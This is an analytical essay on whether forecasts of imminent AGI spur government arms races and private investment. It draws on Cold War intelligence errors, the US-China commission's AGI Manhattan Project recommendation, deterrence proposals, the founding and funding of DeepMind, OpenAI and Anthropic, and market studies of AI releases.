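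The project's launch had caused fear in the United States that Japan would leapfrog the American computer industry. American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. This programme to develop intelligent machines, including tanks that could steer themselves, ran for about ten years and cost roughly $1 billion, more than twice as much as the Japanese project. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992), a South Korean assessment of the Japanese project, adds that the project also helped to prompt Britain's Alvey programme.

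The *New York Times* also reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more money from the government. This is weaker evidence than a confession, because the speakers were anonymous and were talking about other people, but researchers did stand to gain if the government took the threat from Japan seriously. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, complained that outsiders had exaggerated his aims and then judged him against the exaggerated version.

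In 2019 this history came up in an online argument about whether short AGI timelines were similarly exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that a project attracts more funding if success seems near, and that fear of a rival can justify almost any budget. Some organisations said AGI was probably coming within 20 years but kept their reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would bring AGI closer. Sceptics were especially suspicious of these claims, which outsiders had no way to check.

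Other participants objected that many of the people who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits and had no product to sell, although one sceptic answered that nonprofits and universities also gain from announcing dangers on which they can advise. Another objection was that researchers could also face pressure to say AGI was far off, since leading researchers were then saying so and many feared that hype would end in a crash and cost the field its funding. Some readers also objected to calling short timelines a scam when the speakers might be sincere but biased. A further objection was that a secret argument may be a good one even if outsiders cannot tell.

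The sceptics were right about the incentives, but that did not make them right about AI. Six years later, one of them admitted having been "way too bearish" about its practical effects, and thought the boosters of 2019 were right that most people underrated it. Japan's project shows that experts can exaggerate a rival's progress to win funding, but judging whether a particular forecast is exaggerated still requires technical evidence.

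### What three chosen cases can show

These examples show that a mistaken belief about a rival can help to start an expensive race, and that the race can outlast the belief. They don't show how often this happens, because people picked them to illustrate the danger and left out cases where the belief was correct.

In the mid-1950s the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers while its intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet long-range bomber fleet by hundreds. In the 1970s the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly because it assumed that the United States, which had ended its own programme, was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons.

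Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. To estimate how often warnings mislead, a historian would need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, including those that proved correct and those that governments ignored.

*Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article that Haydn Belfield co-wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concludes from the nuclear cases that policymakers should examine claims of a race calmly before they arm in response, because a build-up may be "poorly matched to its security environment". That advice holds even if most warnings are sound, since checking usually costs far less than a crash programme. But it may be hard to follow when a forecast puts AGI only a year or two away, because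 that leaves little time for checking.

Warnings about AGI often combine a claim about the technology with a claim about a rival's progress, and these cases also show that the first can be right when the second is wrong. Szilard was right that the bomb was near but wrong about who was building it. The missile analysts knew that the ICBM worked, because both sides had tested one, but they greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. Only the Fifth Generation alarm was wrong about the technology itself. A forecaster could therefore be right that AGI is close while a government wrongly concludes that a rival is about to build it. Calls for an AGI Manhattan Project depend on both beliefs.

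The nuclear cases are weaker evidence about public announcements because Einstein wrote privately to a president, and the Gaither Report and the missile estimates were secret, although parts of them leaked. Secrecy kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing why he had left, and it kept voters from learning in 1960 that the Army and Navy doubted the missile estimates. A public forecast can alarm more people, but more people can also check it for mistakes.

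## How governments have responded to claims of imminent AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays forecasting AGI by about 2027 and an American government project to build it. That November, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a project. People who fear that talk of imminent AGI will start a race sometimes blame the essays for the recommendation. That claim can be partly tested against the commission's published record, and two years of policy since then show how far the government followed the advice.

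### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because of two trends. AI companies were roughly tripling the computing power behind their leading models each year, and better algorithms were giving a similar gain. Combined, these trends amount to about a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks.

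He translated this growth into abilities by comparing the models to schoolchildren. He estimated that OpenAI's models had gone from preschooler (GPT-2) to smart high-schooler (GPT-4) in four years, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Researchers can measure growth in computing power fairly well, but they have no such measure of the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-schooler, so a reader could accept the trends and still doubt the date. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also thought the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

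Aschenbrenner argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still compete, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to the Chinese Communist Party. He believed no startup could handle superintelligence, so he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

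He also warned that nobody yet knew how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure could be catastrophic. But he thought researchers could solve the problem, and he treated it as one more reason for the United States to stay ahead.

The essays soon reached people outside the AI industry. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised them for general readers within three weeks, and Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media that September. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to profit if investors believed him.

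### The commission's recommendation

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission can advise Congress but cannot start a programme. All 12 members approved the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was to create a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

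The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Their proposal included no measures for keeping AGI under control.

The report's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), shows that China wanted to lead the world in AI and was spending heavily to do so. The Chinese government had set 2030 as its target in a 2017 plan, and one estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion. But the commissioners found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited engineers who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba, who thought the gap was at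 least two years. Some analysts believed that two Chinese models had caught up with GPT-4 by certain measures, although American companies were about to release better models.

During the missile gap scare, American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The commissioners, by contrast, called for an AI race with China while saying that the United States was winning.

### Lovely's criticism

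The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete, with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Yet Reuters had quoted Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely asked why the report left out the evidence for this, if there was any, but did not claim that Helberg was wrong.

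Garrison Lovely thought China's 2017 plan described an ordinary industrial policy. Its target for the size of the Chinese AI industry in 2030 was only slightly above a commercial forecast for that year, and below the same forecast for the American industry. He also found mistakes in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress that suggested poor knowledge of the subject. The report referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that does not exist, and defined AGI both as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

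The pseudonymous writer Gwern added a report from Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake Western science. After meeting officials, investors and researchers in China, Hsu said that the country had no Manhattan Project for AGI and that people there expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two once other countries knew AGI was possible.

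Some readers thought Lovely's evidence was weak too. A public plan from 2017 is little guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and the commission could be right that AGI matters even if it confused the names of chatbots. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing to build AGI was itself fairly convincing.

Not all of the record is public, which weakens that answer. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, did not suggest he was relying on secret evidence. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should always assume China might surprise them, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. In May 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unexpectedly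 strong model, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain."

DeepSeek's success gave Kuiken some reason to expect more surprises. But someone who always assumes a rival is hiding its best work can never find evidence that the rival is behind. Oppenheimer had the same difficulty in 1944, when he suspected the Germans might be faking their ignorance.

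### Whether the essays caused the recommendation

The dates are consistent with the essays having influenced the commission's recommendation of an AGI project. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), in February 2024, four months before the essays appeared, and finished updating its report that October. The technology chapter draws on the hearing but mentions AGI only in the recommendation. This suggests that the AGI project did not come out of the commission's main research and that someone added it later.

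Kuiken says he suggested it, but he did not mention Aschenbrenner in the Axios interview. He said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests he was thinking about the industry as a whole.

The idea of a government project could also have come from sources other than Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the idea entered the mainstream with his essays but that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington organisation, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 to 2027. Company heads were making similar predictions.

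The rivalry with China was older still. In its 2021 *Final Report*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had also created, aimed to preserve the American advantage in AI. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commission created to monitor China would probably have asked for more spending on AI in 2024 even if Aschenbrenner had published nothing.

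The commissioners would have been less likely to make AGI the goal if nobody had been saying that it was near. The essays may have contributed to that choice, but the published record is not enough to separate their influence from that of the company heads or private conversations. The commission's drafts, or testimony from Kuiken about what he had read, might settle the question.

### What the American government did next

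In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true or were on course, but most of the political proposals had made no progress. Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for a government AGI project. Aschenbrenner expected such a project by 2027 or 2028, so that prediction could still come true.

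The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds closest to the commission's proposal, but the order does not set AGI as a goal. Trump called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and gave it to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. He directed the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform that uses AI to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The department said it wanted to double the productivity of American research within a decade. This work could still help companies build more capable AI, but if the government had thought AGI was two years away and would decide the balance of power, it would probably have aimed at AGI directly.

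In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no laboratory of its own. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. Trump said it would keep America in the lead but also consult consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

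Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, say the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027 and will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds. The force could support either faster development or closer oversight.

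Chip controls look more like an effort to win a race, because they are meant to slow China down. But the government began them well before the essays and has not tightened them steadily since. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The commissioners had described this rental loophole in 2024, when iFlytek, a Chinese company blacklisted by the United States, was renting Nvidia chips.

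The decision to sell China better chips is hard to reconcile with a belief that the country is close to a decisive weapon. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That argument makes sense in a long commercial contest, but much less sense if AGI will soon decide the outcome.

### Racing without believing that AGI is near

Some US officials have favoured an AI race while denying that AGI is imminent. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. A few weeks later Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, also said predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had failed.

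Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence wins, but this is poor evidence that he expects machines to surpass people soon. He has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), so he may have meant AI in general.

Governments want to lead in AI for commercial and military reasons that would still apply if everyone expected AGI in 2050. Announcing a short timeline may make that competition more urgent, but researchers would not end it by keeping their forecasts to themselves.

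### How China responded

So far there is little sign of a Chinese AGI programme, which the recommendation was meant to beat and which critics feared it would provoke. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*, 2026). Participants in a series of expert panels reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly said that China was concentrating on spreading AI through existing industries under a strategy called "AI Plus", and warned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI.

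*Two Loops* (2026), by the commission's own researchers, argues that Chinese factories generate valuable data as they adopt AI, and that this could give China an advantage even if the United States kept it from obtaining the best chips for training. A crash programme to build AGI would do little to counter that advantage.

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's goal, and in February 2025 the head of Alibaba said the same of Alibaba while announcing more than $50 billion of investment. The Chinese government could also be running a secret programme, or could start one quickly if it came to believe the United States was about to build AGI.

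China's closest known equivalent to the Manhattan Project is an effort to make its own advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers working on a secretive project had built a prototype of the machine needed to print them, and that people involved made the same comparison. The project was about six years old by then, so neither the essays nor the recommendation can have prompted it. American restrictions seem a likelier cause, and the commissioners acknowledged that export controls had spurred China's chip industry to develop faster.

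### Alternatives to a crash programme

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed that the United States rely on deterrence instead of rushing to build AGI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt was already concerned about competition with China, having chaired the commission that urged the United States in 2021 to preserve its advantage in AI.

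Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that rivals would try to stop the United States from building a weapon it could use to dominate them. A huge AI project would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. China could spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its data centres or their power supply. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could discourage either country from trying to reach superintelligence alone.

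*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that governments make the threat of attacks on AI projects more stable by agreeing which actions would bring which response, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also proposed tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States. Under this plan, the United States and China could keep competing in AI as long as neither made a bid for dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman also expected a crash programme to invite attack, but put more hope in an agreement between the two countries.

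Deterrence of this kind depends on each government knowing how close the other is to superintelligence. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a training run that leads to superintelligence might look much like one that produces a slightly better chatbot. A government that misjudges a rival's progress may act too late for deterrence to work, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary product. An exaggerated announcement by an AI company could make acting too soon more likely, while accurate public information about progress would help governments judge which training runs are dangerous.

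The Federation of American Scientists' panels favoured steps that would be useful whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty, such as improving the government's planning and expertise. Officials can support these steps without believing that AGI is near. The steps would not slow a race that had already begun, but they might help a government check a claim about a rival before acting on it.

### Hearing about the danger as well as the prize

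The commission's recommendation led to some recrimination among people who work on AI safety. One argued that the movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, so it should not be surprised that some of them ignored the warnings and decided to build it first. Another replied that silence would not have helped much, because the power and nearness of AGI become obvious as it starts to arrive. On this view, governments will find out anyway, and it is better for them to hear about the dangers at the same time than to hear only about the potential gains from companies with something to sell.

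After two years of rapid progress in AI, it is harder to believe that governments would have stayed unaware if people had kept quiet about AGI. It is less clear whether hearing about the dangers changes what governments do. Kuiken recommended a race for AGI despite knowing about the danger. When Axios asked how he had weighed the possibility that humans could lose control of AGI, he said that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way".

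Aschenbrenner's essays are a weak test of the argument, even if Kuiken read them. Aschenbrenner warned about losing control, but he also claimed that the free world's survival depended on winning. A reader who accepted both would have had good reason to race. A warning that nobody could yet control superintelligence, whoever built it, might have led to a different recommendation.

### Warnings that led towards caution

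The evidence that warnings about AI influenced António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is more direct than any evidence linking Aschenbrenner's essays to the commission. In June 2023, two weeks after leading scientists and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Guterres publicly cited experts who had compared the threat to nuclear war. He said the world must take them seriously and supported the idea of an international AI agency like the one for nuclear energy.

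Warnings about extreme risks also helped shape Britain's summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The 2023 statement named no date for AGI, so these responses show that a warning can prompt governments to act without predicting that AGI is near.

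Governments did not keep up this level of concern. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He did so after months of public warnings that superintelligence might be very near, but he had wanted international oversight since at least 2023, so the recent forecasts may have affected the deadline more than the aim. He cannot compel any country to accept a framework, just as the commission could not compel Congress to fund an AGI project, which Congress has not done after two years.

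## Evidence on whether claims of near AGI bring in investment

Private investors have funded several AGI projects, while Congress has funded none. Some critics of short-timeline claims think the claims helped raise this money, and so brought AGI closer, by convincing investors that AGI was near but not that it was dangerous.

To show that this has happened, a researcher would need evidence that:

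- investors came to expect AGI sooner because of the claims
- they then invested money they would otherwise have put elsewhere
- the money reached companies building the most advanced AI, and did not simply replace another investor's
- those companies made faster progress as a result.

Anyone who blames safety advocates in particular would also have to show that investors came to believe AGI is near because of them, and not because of company heads or from trying the products.

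### How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

In 2010, when few people were interested in AI, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build AGI. Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind describes how they found a backer. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to surpass humans, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who worried about superintelligence. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

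Thiel liked the idea partly because few others did. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, he had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. A louder public campaign about AGI might have put off an investor like him. Years of contact with Yudkowsky also didn't win him over to the warnings. In a 2025 lecture that Gizmodo reported, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

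Elon Musk invested in DeepMind because he had heard about the danger of superintelligent machines, unlike the investors whom critics worry about. He told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that such machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested so that he could be closer to the technology.

Fear of AGI also helped to create OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. That July Musk fell out with Larry Page, then head of Google, over whether AI would destroy humanity. By the end of the year Musk and Altman had helped to found OpenAI.

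Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought a deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under much tighter controls. Musk now says that the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's split from it unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

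In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton, in *The end is nigh*, repeats the remark about OpenAI as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

The DeepMind part of the tweet fits what Metz and colleagues found. The OpenAI part is supported only by Altman's word, and he had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who was publicly accusing AI companies of endangering everyone. In his 2015 email, Altman gave Google as the reason to act and did not mention Yudkowsky, although people often absorb an idea without crediting whoever spread it.

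These stories are better evidence about warnings in general than about short timelines. In his email, Altman treats AI as inevitable but gives no date. The stories also suggest that the warnings may have done more to inspire founders than to persuade investors. Warnings alone did not raise much money. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment so that it would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, but as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI says it later realised that it had to change its structure to attract enough capital. It set up a for-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

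### Nearness as a sales pitch

In 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on the company's pitch deck. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

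An investor who believed this forecast had a strong reason to invest immediately. Amazon and Google together committed $6 billion to Anthropic that year. But both companies also rent out computing power, which Anthropic needed in huge quantities, so they could have invested without believing the forecast.

OpenAI was more explicit in March 2025, when it announced a $40 billion round under the title "New funding to build towards AGI". Masayoshi Son, the head of lead investor SoftBank, had already predicted superintelligence within ten years, so he did not need safety researchers to persuade him that it was near.

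Company heads have since made even stronger claims. In July 2026 Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period when AI rapidly transforms the world. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research. Investors in such a company are betting that AI will soon be able to do much of a researcher's job.

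Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, which he named Situational Awareness after his essays, was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. This is the clearest case of a prediction of near AGI attracting money. But when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers. The companies benefit only indirectly, because the purchases support their share prices and make it easier to raise money later.

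The fund collapsed in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. It had borrowed heavily to invest in AI companies and lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund was investing again by early August, with a $400 million bet. The loss is weak evidence about whether AGI is near, because an investor who borrows heavily can be right about the next five years and still lose everything in one bad month.

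### How markets react to AI news

The best test would compare markets before and after someone credible announced that AGI was near, on days when no company released a new model. The closest studies look at model releases instead, so they measure how investors respond to the technology.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 AI releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them, so either belief should push yields up.

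Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects them from the public. The fall was statistically significant only for releases around which the median forecast for AGI had moved to an earlier date.

This seems to suggest that investors care about how near AGI is, but the direction of the change is hard to explain. Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that each release lowered expected growth in consumption, or made both catastrophe and extreme abundance seem less likely. They also discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds.

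A second study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), casts doubt on the link with AGI. It covered 47 releases, including 23 open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined effect was near zero. Forecasts of AGI's arrival had shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so if news about AGI's date were driving yields, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date forward and those that pushed it back.

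Share prices bear more directly on the question, because higher prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the shares most and least exposed to AI. Over the three days around 29 releases by leading developers, the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points. Around 36 releases by other developers, the gap was about 0.3 points. The larger response to leading developers' releases is consistent with investors judging the technology itself.

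Ben West had worried that his research on AI progress would encourage investment, but he noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, when he published it. This is one informal observation, and Nvidia's share price moves for many reasons.

### Revenue, demonstrations and competition

Investors also had more ordinary reasons to spend. Anthropic (2025) reported raising $13 billion that September, after its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. Its finance chief attributed the investment to the company's financial performance. In Anthropic's announcement of a 2026 round, an investor cited large-scale adoption by demanding organisations. Companies choose what to put in a press release, and the same investors may have discussed AGI in private. But growth that fast would attract even investors who thought AGI was decades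 away.

Demonstrations have also changed minds where predictions had not. Metz and colleagues describe a dinner at which Bill Gates told Altman that he doubted large language models could work. Gates said he would stay sceptical until one could do something that required critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology test. In August 2022 OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. Microsoft was adding the technology to its products by October.

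Large technology companies were competing for AI researchers well before most executives talked about AGI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects unusually well. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for the three researchers, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The bidders could see commercial uses for image recognition whether or not it led to AGI.

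Competition has since become much more expensive. Anthropic's recent agreements include up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. A cloud company that supplies an AI developer gains a large customer and keeps that developer from depending on a rival, so the cloud company can profit even if AGI never arrives.

Fear of AGI helped to create some of the competing AI companies. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between those two companies. If so, safety concerns may have sped up AI mainly by leading people to found new companies, even if those concerns persuaded few investors directly.

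### How large the effect could be now

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, though not all of it is for AI. At that rate, they would spend as much as Thiel's first investment in DeepMind about every minute and a half.

A safety researcher who says today that AGI is near is therefore unlikely to change total spending by a noticeable percentage. The companies have their own forecasts, unreleased models and years of sales figures. But if public warnings raised spending by even 1%, they would add $7.4 billion, more than 50 times what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit.

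West thought that most venture capital firms were too small to invest in the leading developers, and that those expecting AI revenue to soar tended to back startups building products on other companies' models. That limit matters less now that anyone who expects AGI soon can buy shares in Anthropic, which sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

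The effect was probably larger before 2020, and largest around 2010, when a single introduction could help a company find its first backer. But such help may have been essential only briefly. By about 2012, several large companies were bidding for neural-network researchers, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $650 million after Page had seen its software play Atari games.

### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

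Some critics go further and say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes an academic version of this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He says that companies and venture capitalists keep money and attention coming by promising a transformation too vague and distant for anyone to check. In his view, talk of existential risk helps them present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty and themselves as humanity's rightful guardians.

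His paper is theoretical. He analyses statements by AI leaders but does not test whether companies that made such promises raised more money than similar companies that did not. His account also fits short timelines rather badly, since anyone who waits a year can check a prediction that superintelligence will arrive by then.

An investor may take a company's warning that its product might kill people as a sign that the technology is powerful and that the company is responsible enough to be trusted with it. This weakens the usual reply to the claim that such warnings are marketing, which is that they are an odd way to sell a product. A carmaker that gave one would lose customers and attract regulators. The reply is a good defence of campaigners, who want governments to stop the product and have nothing to sell.

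Private correspondence is better evidence of sincerity than public statements. Altman's 2015 email is imperfect evidence because he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and might fund the project. An email that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to Musk in September 2017 is better evidence because it put funding at risk. Sutskever warned that the company's proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator through AGI. Musk, one of OpenAI's main funders, replied within minutes that he would stop paying until the others committed themselves to staying.

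Sincere warnings can bring in money, as Musk's investment in DeepMind shows. A warning could therefore do harm even if the speaker believed it.

### What would have happened without the warnings

Some people in AI safety think their community made things better, even if it helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI. They argue that AGI would otherwise have come from financial firms or technology companies that cared less about the danger. Others think the community made the situation much worse by creating more competitors. Both views depend on what would have happened without the community, which nobody can observe.

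Without the warnings, DeepMind and OpenAI might not have existed, but Hinton's research and Google's money still would have. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Google might have developed chatbots at about the same time, or it might have left the research unused for years because no rival was forcing it to hurry.

The effect of AGI claims on later funding is also hard to isolate. Company heads tend to make bolder claims about AGI as their models improve and their sales grow, so investors receive all three kinds of news together. Notes from investors' meetings might show which of them mattered, but firms seldom publish these. Investors' later accounts are a poor substitute, because people who made a fortune from early bets on AI have good reason to remember those bets as foresight.

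## What researchers and laboratories have withheld about AI progress

Some researchers decided to publish less because they feared that news of AI progress would attract money and rivals. Several wrote down their rules and reasons, so outsiders can see what they thought was dangerous to reveal. Most of them withheld research methods, but few hid how soon they expected AGI.

### When true information does harm

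In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the risks of spreading true information. If AGI is decades away, a claim that it is two years away may still do harm, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it is false.

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by what people pass on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, that a capable person can develop without further help. Showing that something is possible can also create a hazard, because others then know that their efforts could succeed.

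An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to an idea that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to consider, and public debate about the most dangerous ones shortens the search. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

A researcher who expects AGI soon could withhold a technique, evidence that larger models keep improving, or the belief that AGI is near. A rival can use a technique directly. Evidence that larger models keep improving gives investors and governments reason to think that spending more is likely to pay off, though it doesn't show a rival how to build the models. A prediction that AGI is near is the least useful to a rival. People have publicly predicted AGI for decades, so any harm from another prediction probably comes from the attention it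 draws.

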